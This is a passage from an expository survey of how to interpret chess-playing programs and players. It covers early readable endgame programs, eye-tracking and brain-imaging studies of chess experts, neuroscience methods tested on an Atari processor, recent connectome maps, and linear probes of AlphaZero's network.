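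Van Emden and Vellino try to show that economy alone leads towards the window. They imagine a chart of all programs that play an endgame perfectly, with memory on one axis and processing on the other, and keep only those that no other program beats on both. The remaining programs form a curve that bends towards zero, because a little extra calculation allows the full table to be compressed a great deal, and a modest table saves much of the calculation in a full search. In both cases, the returns then diminish. On the same chart, van Emden and Vellino draw the computers that a given sum of money would buy. The cheapest computer that can play the endgame meets the curve somewhere in the middle, near the designs that use rules and goals.

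The argument is easier to accept for the whole of chess than for this endgame, since any computer on sale can hold the endgame's four million positions. A table for the whole game, at ten bytes for each of roughly 10^50 positions, would take 10^51 bytes, so any practical program has to compromise between memory and calculation.

A good compromise between storing the whole game and searching may still be unreadable. Leela's network is tiny compared with a table of the whole game and plays very well without searching, but nobody can follow it. Van Emden and Vellino acknowledge that they don't know how to place neural networks on their chart. They also based their curve on general reasoning about compression and search, without measuring actual programs. The curve gives good reason to expect strong programs to avoid both extremes, but it is only weak evidence that people will understand the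 programs in between. To be understood, a program has to use tests and goals that a person can recognise.

### Small decision trees from an expert's examples

Huberman had translated the books by hand, and Michie's group at Edinburgh looked for a faster way to get recognisable ideas into a program. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, argue that experts usually overestimate how well they can state their own rules, especially when the skill is complex, which would make interviews with them an unreliable source. They point out that experts teach apprentices largely through well-chosen examples. A learning algorithm could perhaps use the same examples.

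The algorithm was ID3, by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan. It takes a list of examples, each described by the answers to a fixed set of questions, and produces a decision tree, which reaches a verdict by asking those questions one at a time. At each point it picks the question that leaves the least uncertainty. If a fraction *p* of a group of examples belongs to one class and the rest to another, the uncertainty in bits is:

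H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose an expert wants a rule for whether White's pawn can reach the last rank before Black's king catches it. He supplies eight positions, and the pawn succeeds in four of them, so the uncertainty, H, is 1. One question is whether Black's king can get within reach of the pawn's path. It can in three positions, and the pawn fails in all of them. In the other five, the pawn succeeds four times. The uncertainty is 0 for the first group and 0.72 for the second, which gives a weighted average of 0.45.

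Another question is whether White's own king is in the way. It is in two of the eight positions, both failures, and the other six are four successes and two failures. The average uncertainty after this question is 0.69. ID3 therefore asks about Black's king first. If White's king is in the way in the one failure left after that question, asking about it separates that failure from the four successes, and two questions complete the tree.

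A tree for a whole endgame is much harder to read. ID3 chooses whichever question separates the examples best, so the questions may go from the edge of the board to the distance between two pieces to a possible check, without following any plan a player would recognise. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, has the expert first split the problem into named parts. ID3 then derives a separate tree for each part from examples of that part alone. A higher tree can use the result of a lower one as the answer to a single question. If a finished tree gets a position wrong, the expert adds that position to the examples and runs ID3 again.

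Alen Shapiro tried this on two endgames. In the first, White has a king and pawn against a lone king, with Black to move, and the rule must determine whether White can win. Shapiro used one top-level tree with five parts under it. One part covered whether the pawn could run to promotion, another covered pawns at the edge of the board, a third covered whether White could reach a standard winning pattern, and the other two covered pawns on particular ranks.

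In the second endgame, White is to move and has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, against a king and rook. Promoting at once often fails. With White's king on e8 and Black's rook on h2, for example, Black answers the promotion with a check on h8, then takes the new queen on a8 when White's king steps aside, a tactic called a skewer. The former Scottish champion Danny Kopec acted as the expert and supplied examples. The solution has nine trees on four levels, including parts for a delayed skewer, a double attack, a threatened checkmate and a check to White's king. A reader who doubts how a position was classified can find the tree responsible and examine it alone. The program could also print a commentary on how it had classified a position, which Shapiro calls self-commenting.

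The structured rule for the second endgame was 100% correct. This was a demanding test, because Shapiro had the complete table for the endgame and International Masters regarded the classification as difficult. He also let ID3 work on the whole problem without named parts, and 50 of the resulting trees were 100% correct too. Splitting the problem gave people a rule they could follow, but it wasn't necessary for accuracy, and the expert had to choose the parts.

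Shapiro's rules do less than Huberman's program. They determine whether White can win, but don't identify the winning move. A player could apply such a rule to the position after each legal move and avoid any move that gives up the win. That wouldn't necessarily bring checkmate closer, since several moves may keep the win while only one makes progress. The second endgame is also small, with fewer than 240,000 ways to place the other three pieces when the pawn is fixed on a7.

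### Explaining a combination after finding it

Another Edinburgh student kept the fast search and tried to give reasons for its results. Coplan's (1983) *The experimental and theoretical validation of a new search algorithm* describes VIRGO, a special-purpose machine he built to solve chess combinations, the forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate.

Like Deep Blue's chips, VIRGO tests in each search only whether a side can get more than a target value, so it narrows down the exact value by changing the target. In one of Kevin Coplan's examples, all values lie between −64 and 64. A search with a target of 0 shows that the side to move can get at least 3. A second search, with a target of 33, shows that it can get at most 3, so the value is exactly 3. These searches give the machine the value and a line of play, but no explanation of the moves in terms that a player would use.

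Coplan connected VIRGO to a larger computer to supply an explanation. The larger computer's programs first ran tests on the main line to find out what had caused each move. They then compared the results with templates for named ideas, such as a pin, a fork or a decoy, and turned the matching templates into English.

In the knight puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, the sacrifice is a decoy because it draws a black pawn off the file where White's rook gives checkmate. To establish this, a program has to show that the checkmate depends on the pawn having left the file, not just that the sacrifice came shortly before the checkmate.

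Coplan's programs had an advantage over a commentator who supplies a plausible story, because they could query VIRGO again while building an explanation. For example, the decoy explanation would fail if the checkmate still worked with the pawn on its original square. Coplan tried the system on selected positions and reported deficiencies that he thought he could correct by extending the method. Even a correct explanation of this kind describes the position more than it describes how VIRGO chose the move. VIRGO found the combination by testing whether it could exceed a target, and the idea of a decoy came only afterwards. In Huberman's program, by contrast, the smaller area that explains the king move is also why the program accepted it.

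### Small endgames and the whole game

The readable programs of this period worked on endgames with three to five pieces, while machines that searched faster were winning the main competition. Belle was world computer champion in 1980, and Coplan attributes its success to the special hardware it used for searching. He contrasts Belle with a program by the French researcher Jacques Pitrat that solved combinations by making plans, as people do. Pitrat's program had trouble because the number of plans exploded, just as the number of moves does in an ordinary search.

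Even in the endgame, one extra piece was enough to cause serious difficulty. In *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, Timothy Niblett (1982) studied Advice Language 1, a system Michie had based on Huberman's forcing trees. The programmer gives it goals to reach and conditions that must stay true on the way, and the system searches for moves that satisfy both. Ivan Bratko had used it to write a strategy for king and rook against king, which Niblett proved correct.

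Niblett then looked at king and knight against king and rook, where the side with the knight is trying to survive. He built a complete table of the endgame and found mistakes in the advice Bratko had written for that side. Bratko's second version was also wrong. The table showed that even chess masters find correct play hard here, which Niblett hadn't expected. Efforts to correct the advice led to a system that he calls "conceptually opaque", even though it was written in a readable language. Niblett then built a strategy in layers for the simpler endgame of king and pawn against king. The layers let him add knowledge a little at a time, and he proved the resulting strategy correct.

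McCarthy, who had complained that tournaments rewarded speed over understanding, thought that the success of search hid how much of its work was unnecessary. *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) discusses a pawn endgame from Hans Berliner's 1974 thesis, in which White's king has to walk around a chain of blocked pawns and capture a black pawn on e6. Berliner had argued that a program searching five plies would miss this plan and move the king towards the centre. McCarthy asked participants in the 1989 world computer championship to try the position, and every program solved it in 3 to 20 seconds.

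A person needs much less calculation. White's pawn on f6 threatens to promote, so Black's king must stay on one of eight squares from which it can stop the pawn. Its exact moves among those squares don't matter while White's king walks to c5. From there White can always reach the pawn on e6, and captures it within ten moves. If the walk takes five moves and Black has three choices each time, there are 3^5, or 243, sequences of replies, and one argument covers them all. McCarthy adds that if White's king started further away, on h3, capturing the pawn would take 14 moves, but the problem would be no harder for a person.

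He proposed that programs use condensed move trees, in which one branch stands for a whole process, such as White's king walking to c5 while Black's stays on the eight squares. A second branch covers Black's king leaving those squares, and White then advances the pawn. He also praised Huberman for comparing positions, since he believed that players judge a position in relation to others.

His example makes a good case that the programs did far more work than the problem required. It doesn't show how a program could find the plan, and McCarthy wrote that the mathematical theory connecting ordinary trees with condensed ones was still missing. He also admitted that Huberman's ideas did not apply to the full game. Small changes to the position show the difficulty. With a white pawn on a6 and a black one on a7, the plan fails as stated, although White can still win another way. With a white pawn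 on b4 and a black one on b5, the game is a draw. A search accounts for the extra pawns automatically, but someone relying on the plan has to notice that they matter.

A related weakness of Shapiro's method is that the expert must already know how to divide the problem. Michie and Hayes-Michie chose an endgame that experts might not know how to divide, king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines from Thompson's table and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. Some of the others may have been busy, but Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had put them off.

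The endgame scholar John Roycroft had earlier studied two bishops against a knight but only partly mastered it. Michie's group therefore began trying to automate the choice of parts as well, using Stephen Muggleton's programs Duce and Cigol, which invent intermediate concepts from raw examples. Such a concept could make a set of rules much shorter, but a player would still have to work out what it meant on the board.

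## Measuring eyes and brains during play

Experts can't always state what they know, and de Groot's think-aloud protocols didn't record what his players noticed before they began to speak. Eye trackers and brain scanners provide evidence that doesn't depend on what a player can put into words.

### Where players look

When a person studies a chessboard, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. Each pause is called a fixation. Sheridan and Reingold (2014), in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, used a tracker that measured the position of the right eye a thousand times a second, with an error of less than half a degree. Each square took up 3.4 degrees, so they could usually tell which one a player was looking at.

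Seventeen experts, with an average rating of 2223, and 24 unrated club players tried to find White's best move in eight chess problems. Each problem had two versions that differed by a single piece, a bishop in one and a knight in the other. This change moved the solution to a different part of the board. In one problem, White could give checkmate with a rook on the left side in the first version, but had to move a knight on the other side in the second. The squares that mattered in one version were irrelevant in the other, so a general habit of looking at one side of the board could not explain the results.

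The experts found the best move 93% of the time and the novices 52%. Sheridan and Reingold analysed only the correct answers, to avoid comparing players who had understood a position with players who hadn't. Experts averaged 2.19 fixations on their first visit to the relevant area and 1.39 on their first visit to the irrelevant one. The novices' figures were almost equal, at 2.05 and 1.98. Over the whole problem, novices also spent more time on the relevant squares, but the experts began to favour them within their first five fixations, which take only a second or two.

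These results support de Groot's view that strong players see early what matters in a position. William Chase and Herbert Simon later proposed that experts have memorised many groups of pieces, which they called chunks. In their experiment, a master remembered positions from real games better than two weaker players did, but had no advantage when the pieces stood on random squares.

Eye movements can also mark a stage of thinking that de Groot had to judge from his players' words. Sheridan and Reingold describe an earlier analysis of the first ten seconds of a problem. Experts began with short fixations and then changed to longer ones, while intermediate players kept making short ones for the full ten seconds. The researchers interpreted the change to mean that the experts had finished taking in the position and begun to work on it.

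Most of these experiments used a screen and a chin rest. Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2024), in *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, gave players eye-tracking glasses and eleven problems on a real board, ranging from checkmate in one move to checkmate in six. Experts made fewer fixations in total than weaker players, but relative to the time they took, they looked more often at the important areas and at empty squares between pieces.

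Experts can take in several pieces at once by looking between them, but this makes their gaze harder to interpret. *It Takes Two* compared experts and novices who had to identify a chess piece on a board. Novices tended to look directly at the piece, whereas experts looked beside it or at the centre of the board. An observer who assumes that players are thinking about whatever they look at will therefore be wrong more often about stronger players. An expert who never looks directly at a bishop may still have noticed it.

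### A familiar move that holds a player's attention

Eye movements can help explain why a player missed a good move. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, showed 17 experts and 17 novices four positions in which White seemed to have a familiar checkmate in one corner, but Black's pieces prevented it. The experts were probably the same people as in the 2014 study, since their number, average rating and range of ratings are identical. The two sets of results may therefore not be independent.

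In one position, the bishop check that seemed to begin the checkmate was still a good move, but a knight move elsewhere was better. Eight of the 17 players in each group chose the bishop check. They kept looking at the corner throughout the problem, while the nine experts who found the knight move gradually shifted their gaze to other parts of the board. In the other three positions, the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from the corner.

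An earlier experiment by Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet shows how eye movements can correct a player's own account. They asked experts for the fastest checkmate in a position that had a familiar one in five moves and a less familiar one in three. The experts found the five-move checkmate and reported that they were looking for a quicker one, but the eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the one they had found. They may still have been sincere, since they were describing what they were trying to do.

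The time a player spends looking at an area is still ambiguous. Across the four positions in the 2013 study, experts spent 62% of their time on the corner and novices 63%, which suggests that it held both groups' attention equally. But the experts looked at it more often, 27 times compared with 18 for the novices, and for less time on each visit. One expert who had chosen the better knight move explained afterwards that the knight could later go to b4 and perhaps a6 to join the attack. Sheridan and Reingold point out that some looks at the corner may therefore have been part of working out the good plan rather than a failure to give up the bad one.

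Eye movements reveal even less about a long line of analysis. If a player imagines a bishop capturing on d5, a knight recapturing and a second white piece taking the knight, all three moves end on the same square. The player may look at d5 throughout, so the record would be much the same as for someone who had considered only the first capture. When van Opheusden and colleagues compared eye movements with planning, they had to use their model to identify lines people might have been following.

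### Brain activity in expert players

Researchers usually measure activity inside a healthy person's brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons by several seconds. The scanner repeatedly measures one value for each small block of the brain, and each block contains a very large number of neurons. Researchers compare these values between two groups of people or two tasks and report where in the brain the values differ.

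Several of the best-known experiments used shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Players in a scanner saw checkmate problems with solutions of 7 to 15 moves, counting both sides. Solvers normally have to give the whole sequence, but these players had to give only the first move. *The Neural System of Postdecision Evaluation in Rostral Frontal Cortex* explains that the experimenters wanted to isolate the rapid choice of a move, since highly skilled players can quickly get an idea of the first move in most such problems.

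*A multimodal MRI dataset of professional chess players* summarises a study in which Wan and colleagues found that this rapid choice activated a circuit connecting the precuneus, near the back of the brain, with the caudate, deep inside it. The result suggests which parts of the brain help an expert choose a good move quickly, but it doesn't show why the expert thought of moving a silver general instead of a rook.

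The later paper on shogi reports unexpected activity in the front part of the brain after the player had decided on a move. Some of what a scanner records during a chess or shogi problem may therefore come from the player judging a move already chosen. Because the blood signal is slow, separating this from the activity of choosing the move takes careful timing.

Other studies look at how players recognise positions. In *The temporo-parietal junction contributes to global gestalt perception*, chess experts and novices saw a series of images and judged whether each matched the one before. When the images showed chess, the experts had more activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, an area on the side of the brain, towards the back. The two groups did not differ significantly when the images showed faces, which makes it unlikely that the experts' brains simply responded more strongly to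 everything. However, the reported statistics imply that only 15 people took part, and matching two images is a very different task from choosing a move.

*It Takes Two* also included fMRI scans of players as they identified chess pieces, decided whether a piece was giving check, and did a control task without chess. Experts were faster only in the chess tasks, and their skilled recognition engaged areas on the sides of both hemispheres. These areas are probably involved in identifying the pieces and how they relate to one another, which players must do to analyze any line.

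Electrodes on the scalp are better at showing when brain activity happens than where. *Quick concurrent responses to global and local cognitive information underlie intuitive understanding* reports recordings from shogi players who had five seconds to memorise a position. Some positions came from games, and in others the experimenters had shuffled the same pieces among the same squares. The recordings suggested that experts process the overall formation and its details at about the same time. *Large-Scale Brain Networks in Board Game Experts* describes a study in which chess grandmasters had more bursts of rapid electrical activity than amateurs during matches. The bursts might come from retrieving chunks from memory, but the recordings alone don't establish that.

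Suppose two masters are scanned while studying de Groot's position A. One is considering taking the knight in the centre with a bishop, the other with a knight. Both are recognising pieces, imagining exchanges and comparing results, so the same brain regions are likely to be active. Because a scan averages activity over large blocks of neurons, the two scans could look almost identical, even though one player is about to win a bishop and the other is about to let Black escape. Most regions also contribute to several kinds of task, so activity in a region doesn't establish which task it is contributing to.

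### Testing neuroscience methods on a processor

Jonas and Kording had a similar problem when they studied the Atari processor. They averaged the switching of transistors over patches of the chip, much as fMRI and electrodes average over neurons. The averages had rhythms that differed from patch to patch and looked surprisingly like brain recordings. Some researchers would treat such rhythms in a brain as a clue to how its regions communicate. But Jonas and Kording knew that the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation and revealed little about how information flowed through it.

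Engineers can describe exactly how the processor works. It reads an instruction from memory, and a circuit called the decoder switches on the parts needed to carry it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers, an adder combines them and the processor stores the result. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience methods would lead an investigator to this description.

The removal of single transistors was less clean than it sounds. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game. Most transistors stopped all three games or none, but 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (Their published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

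The test would also miss anything a game needs only after its first frame. Suppose Donkey Kong needs an adder to draw its first frame, but Pitfall doesn't use the same adder until a second later. Both games need the adder's transistors, but the experiment would count them as unnecessary for Pitfall.

Jonas and Kording applied tuning analysis, a standard method for studying neurons in the visual system, to transistors. They counted how often each transistor switched on during the 100 time steps before a pixel appeared, then plotted the count against the pixel's brightness. For a few transistors, the count peaked clearly at one brightness, as it might for a neuron that responded best to a certain shade of grey. Since these transistors had no direct part in setting the brightness, Jonas and Kording suspected that the counts reflected different stages of the game.

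Suppose the processor clears a dark screen at one stage and draws bright letters at the next. A transistor that helps count the letters will switch more often while the pixels are bright, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that it responds to brightness. Changing only the colours could expose the mistake, because the transistor would also switch more often for black letters on a white screen.

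The connection analysis began with a complete wiring diagram that an earlier team had reconstructed from microscope photographs of the chip. Jonas and Kording took the part of the processor with three registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation, and used an algorithm to group its transistors by their pattern of connections. One group contained the transistors that retain a stored value. Other groups mostly reversed a signal, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip.

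These groups correspond to real functions, so the analysis partly succeeded. But a neuroscientist might mistake them for different types of cell, even though the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the differences come from the surrounding circuits. The groups also don't show that the processor reads an instruction, decodes it and adds two numbers.

Jonas and Kording also tried to infer connections from activity alone. They used Granger causality, a method that counts one region as influencing another if its past activity improves predictions of the other's future activity. The method correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it falsely detected communication between two independent parts of the decoder. The researchers could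 tell which results were correct only because they had the wiring diagram.

### Is the chip a fair test?

Some neuroscientists thought the comparison proved little about brains. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls it "provocative, but misleading". A processor can run many programs on the same hardware, whereas a brain's connections change as it learns, so its hardware and software are the same thing. Brains also vary in how they respond to the same situation and have backup circuits that can take over when others fail.

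The difference between hardware and software is a good reason to expect some methods to work better on brains. An adder serves every program that needs to add, but a circuit in an animal may do one job for life. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing a single neuron in a fly or a worm can markedly affect a particular behaviour. Sejnowski's other two points make the brain look harder to study. If a backup circuit takes over after an injury, the experimenter may conclude that the injured part did nothing.

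Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic, telling Science News that neuroscientists can attribute functions to different brain areas without understanding how the brain computes. He still expected the right data to be useful. Jonas was arguing for theories that experiments can test, and he did not oppose collecting data either.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, the neuroscientist Tyler Benster compares the chip experiment with work on larval zebrafish. Vladimirov and colleagues moved stripes beneath a fish to make it seem to be drifting in a current, and the fish swam to hold its place. They recorded nearly all the neurons in its brain, then destroyed small groups whose activity matched its swimming. Some fish swam less vigorously, as expected, but fish swam more often after losing one area thought to be important for swimming.

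Benster concludes that neurons whose activity matches a task may not be necessary for it. He has more hope for another part of the same study, in which the researchers stimulated small groups of neurons and watched which others responded. An engineer could identify an adder in a similar way, by setting its inputs and reading its output. The method depends on choosing the right group to stimulate, and Benster notes that nobody knows whether the brain has an equivalent of an adder, or what it would be.

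Removing several parts at once can also correct some of the errors. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried this on a very small network that played Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person, so it had learned only a little. Removing one neuron and all eleven of its connections had almost no effect. Removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal, so an investigator who tested only whole neurons would have dismissed the most important one.

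Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore removed many combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose either of two neurons can keep the score at 300, and the score falls to zero only if both are removed. Removing them one at a time changes nothing, so both seem useless. The Shapley value instead averages what each neuron adds over every order in which they could join. A neuron adds 300 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so each gets 150. The neuron that had seemed unimportant turned out to have the highest Shapley value.

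This method improves on removing one part at a time, but it ranks parts by importance without describing what they compute. It also requires thousands of games with different parts missing, so it can't be used on human players. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) also warns that researchers who test their methods only on systems they already understand may end up with methods that find only the simple mechanisms they expected.

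### Maps and recordings from 2024 to 2026

Neuroscientists have recently produced much larger wiring diagrams than the one Jonas and Kording started from. A map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. The connections are synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another.

| Animal | Part mapped | Neurons | Synapses | Activity recorded in the same animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
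| Mouse (2025) | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about 82,000 | 523 million | Yes |
| Male fruit fly (2026) | Brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | 125 million | No |
| Six-day-old zebrafish (unfinished) | Whole brain | about 140,000 | – | Yes |

For the mouse map, researchers first recorded brain activity while the mouse watched film clips, including some from *The Matrix* (CBS News, *Scientists map part of a mouse's brain*). They then cut the piece of brain into more than 25,000 slices, photographed each with electron microscopes and used software to reconstruct the cells. The neuron count in the table comes from Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*, and the synapse count comes from Lab Manager. The work took nine years, according to Princeton University (2025), whose researchers did the reconstruction.

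The map of the male fruit fly came out in September 2026 after a collaboration of about ten years. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so researchers can follow pathways from the senses to the muscles. Maps of female flies already exist, and comparing them with this one will begin to show how much wiring varies between individuals.

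The zebrafish project is closest to what someone studying thinking would want, because it combines the wiring of a whole brain with recordings from the same fish during several kinds of behaviour. According to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, correcting the software's reconstruction will take people about 35 working years in total. Research groups can already request early versions of the reconstruction.

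Recordings of single neurons in larger animals cover a much smaller share of the brain. The brain-wide mouse recordings cover, on average, about 4,500 of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain. Researchers combine these recordings by region, so the result describes a typical mouse doing a task many times rather than one mouse making one decision. In people, probes that can distinguish single neurons have so far needed an opening in the skull, so Layard Horsfall and colleagues tested theirs during surgery.

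A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 500,000 times as many as a fly's. Januszewski and Jain write that mapping it isn't yet possible. If each human neuron needed as much checking as a zebrafish neuron, the corrections alone would take over 21 million working years. Better software will reduce that time, and Januszewski and Jain report progress, but human neurons are also larger and have more connections to check.

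Mapping at this level also requires slicing the brain, so nobody can do it to a living player. Researchers would have to record a grandmaster's neurons during play, obtain the brain after death and match the recordings to the map, as they did for the mouse. The wiring might have changed considerably by then. Researchers can scan a living brain repeatedly, but the scans can't distinguish individual neurons.

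A complete map of the connections between a player's neurons, called a connectome, would not be enough to reproduce the player's thinking. The Atari processor could be simulated from its wiring diagram because every transistor follows the same known rule. Neurons come in many types, and a connectome doesn't record exactly how each one responds to its inputs.

Wiring maps have helped explain small circuits. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain that combined a wiring map with other evidence to build a detailed model of how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. The researchers already had a good idea of what that circuit was for, but nobody has identified a circuit that a chess player uses to consider whether Black will recapture with a pawn.

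To look for one, a researcher would need to record the same neurons while the player studied many positions, considering that reply in some and not in others. She would also need a reliable way to tell which positions were which, probably by asking the player. With a chess network, she can choose positions by any fact she can compute from the board, such as whether a pawn can recapture, and compare the network's activations across thousands of them.

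## Reading concepts and positions inside neural networks

The usual tool for such a comparison is the linear probe, which multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into an answer.

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a chess network represents the bishop pair, which a side has while it still has one bishop on the light squares and one on the dark squares. She writes a short function that returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. She then runs the network on many positions, records the activations of one layer and finds the weights that best reproduce the function's answers:

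probability of a bishop pair = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The *z*'s are activations, the *w*'s are the probe's weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose z₁ is 1 when the player has a light-squared bishop and z₂ is 1 when the player has a dark-squared one. Setting both weights to 4 and *b* to −6 works well. Both bishops give a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88, while a single bishop gives −2 and 0.12. The network stays fixed, and she tests the probe on positions she did not use to fit it.

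In this example, no activation represents the bishop pair, because the probe combines two separate facts. The researcher might not need the network at all. The network's input typically includes a grid showing the player's bishops, and a probe that counted them would almost always be right, since a player can get two bishops on the same colour only by promoting a pawn.

### Separating the probe from the network

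One control is to fit the same probe to the network's input. If the score is just as high, the layers have added nothing that the probe can detect. Another control is to fit the probe to a network with random weights. Such a network still passes on some of its input, so a probe can score surprisingly well on it. Only the amount by which the probe scores higher on the trained network reflects learning.

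Researchers can also replace the labels with random ones. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced this method for language, where probes often identify a word's part of speech. For *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), researchers gave each word one of 17 arbitrary labels, to match the 17 real parts of speech, and trained a second probe to predict them. The arbitrary labels follow no rule, so the second probe has to memorise which label goes with which word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

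selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. In the 2019 experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to try a linear probe first. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that nobody can tell whether the probe relied on something irrelevant. The network may still contain the information.

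The control can make a selective probe look unselective. A network's activations usually identify the word, and each word always has the same random label, so a probe that reads the word well will also do well on the control. This breaks the control's assumption that activations can't contain random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real labels, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the most selective of those compared.

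### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Any human concept in its network must therefore have come from the game, not from imitating people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for more than 200 human concepts in the network. They took 93 from the evaluation function of the engine Stockfish 8, including material, mobility and king safety, and wrote another 116 themselves, such as the bishop pair, a pinned knight and an isolated pawn.

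AlphaZero's network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. McGrath and colleagues fitted each probe to between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from human games, and repeated this for every layer at many stages of training. Because a probe with so many weights could easily fit chance patterns in the data, they added a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. They also fitted probes to the network's input and to random numbers.

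For a concept with a numerical value, they scored each probe by:

r² = 1 − Σ(true value − probe's value)² / Σ(true value − average value)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the data contained equal numbers of yes and no answers, and accuracy was rescaled so that guessing also scored 0.

Early in training, Stockfish's total evaluation could barely be read from AlphaZero's network. The r² score began to rise after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onward, it was above 0.75 after the tenth layer. Nobody had trained AlphaZero to agree with Stockfish, so this is good evidence that some human ideas about what makes a position strong are useful to a program that learns the game for itself.

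The probes' scores also changed from layer to layer. The score for whether the opponent could checkmate in one move, if it were the opponent's turn, rose through all the layers, which suggests that the network works out some of the opponent's possible moves before any search begins. The score for Stockfish's evaluation of threats peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues think that later layers either discard this information after using it or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who probed only the last layer might have concluded that the network never represented threats.

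McGrath and colleagues studied how the concepts related to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position by predicting the network's expected result from a weighted sum of them. Material became important first, at about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. When they used only the numbers of pieces, the weights approached the piece values that beginners learn.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he saw these measurements. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps lost because it misvalued material, and that the version from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 mainly because it evaluated king safety better. This order, with material before king safety, roughly matches the probe results.

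### Concepts that fitted badly

Many of the concepts with low scores concerned pawns. One was the number of a side's own pawns on squares of the same colour as its only bishop, which players care about because such pawns get in the bishop's way. The low score could mean that AlphaZero does not compute this number, but it could also result from the penalty on weights, which limits the probe to a few activations. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, spread over many squares, so such a probe will miss some of them.

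McGrath and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in probing for a possible capture of the queen. If the network marks the capture at whichever square the queen occupies, a probe with few weights may cover only the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss captures that the network has marked correctly on other squares. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the general point that a failed linear probe shows only that the information isn't linearly readable at the layer probed.

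A probe's errors can also show where two programs judge positions differently. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe was furthest from Stockfish's total evaluation. In all twelve where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out such a capture because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has more need to account for the capture. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they examined, so they had not picked the result from among many.

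### AlphaZero's openings and human history

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, whereas people's first moves became more varied over time. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety as entropy, in bits. White has 20 legal first moves, and the untrained network is equally likely to choose any of them, which gives an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy in three separate runs had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to a choice among seven or eight equally likely moves.

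In games recorded before 1800, people began so often by moving the king's pawn two squares that the entropy of their first moves was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players was 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves. The directions of change in human play and AlphaZero's are easier to compare than the entropy levels, because the early human figure comes from only 135 games and AlphaZero's training deliberately adds noise that keeps some probability on poor moves.

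AlphaZero's training runs did not always settle on the same openings. In the Ruy Lopez, where White's bishop attacks a knight on c6, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to the Berlin defence, and the other two gave more than 85% to the traditional advance of Black's a-pawn. People had long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik made it fashionable. McGrath and colleagues see little theoretical difference between the replies, so the split probably reflects chance in training rather than different approaches to chess.

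### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

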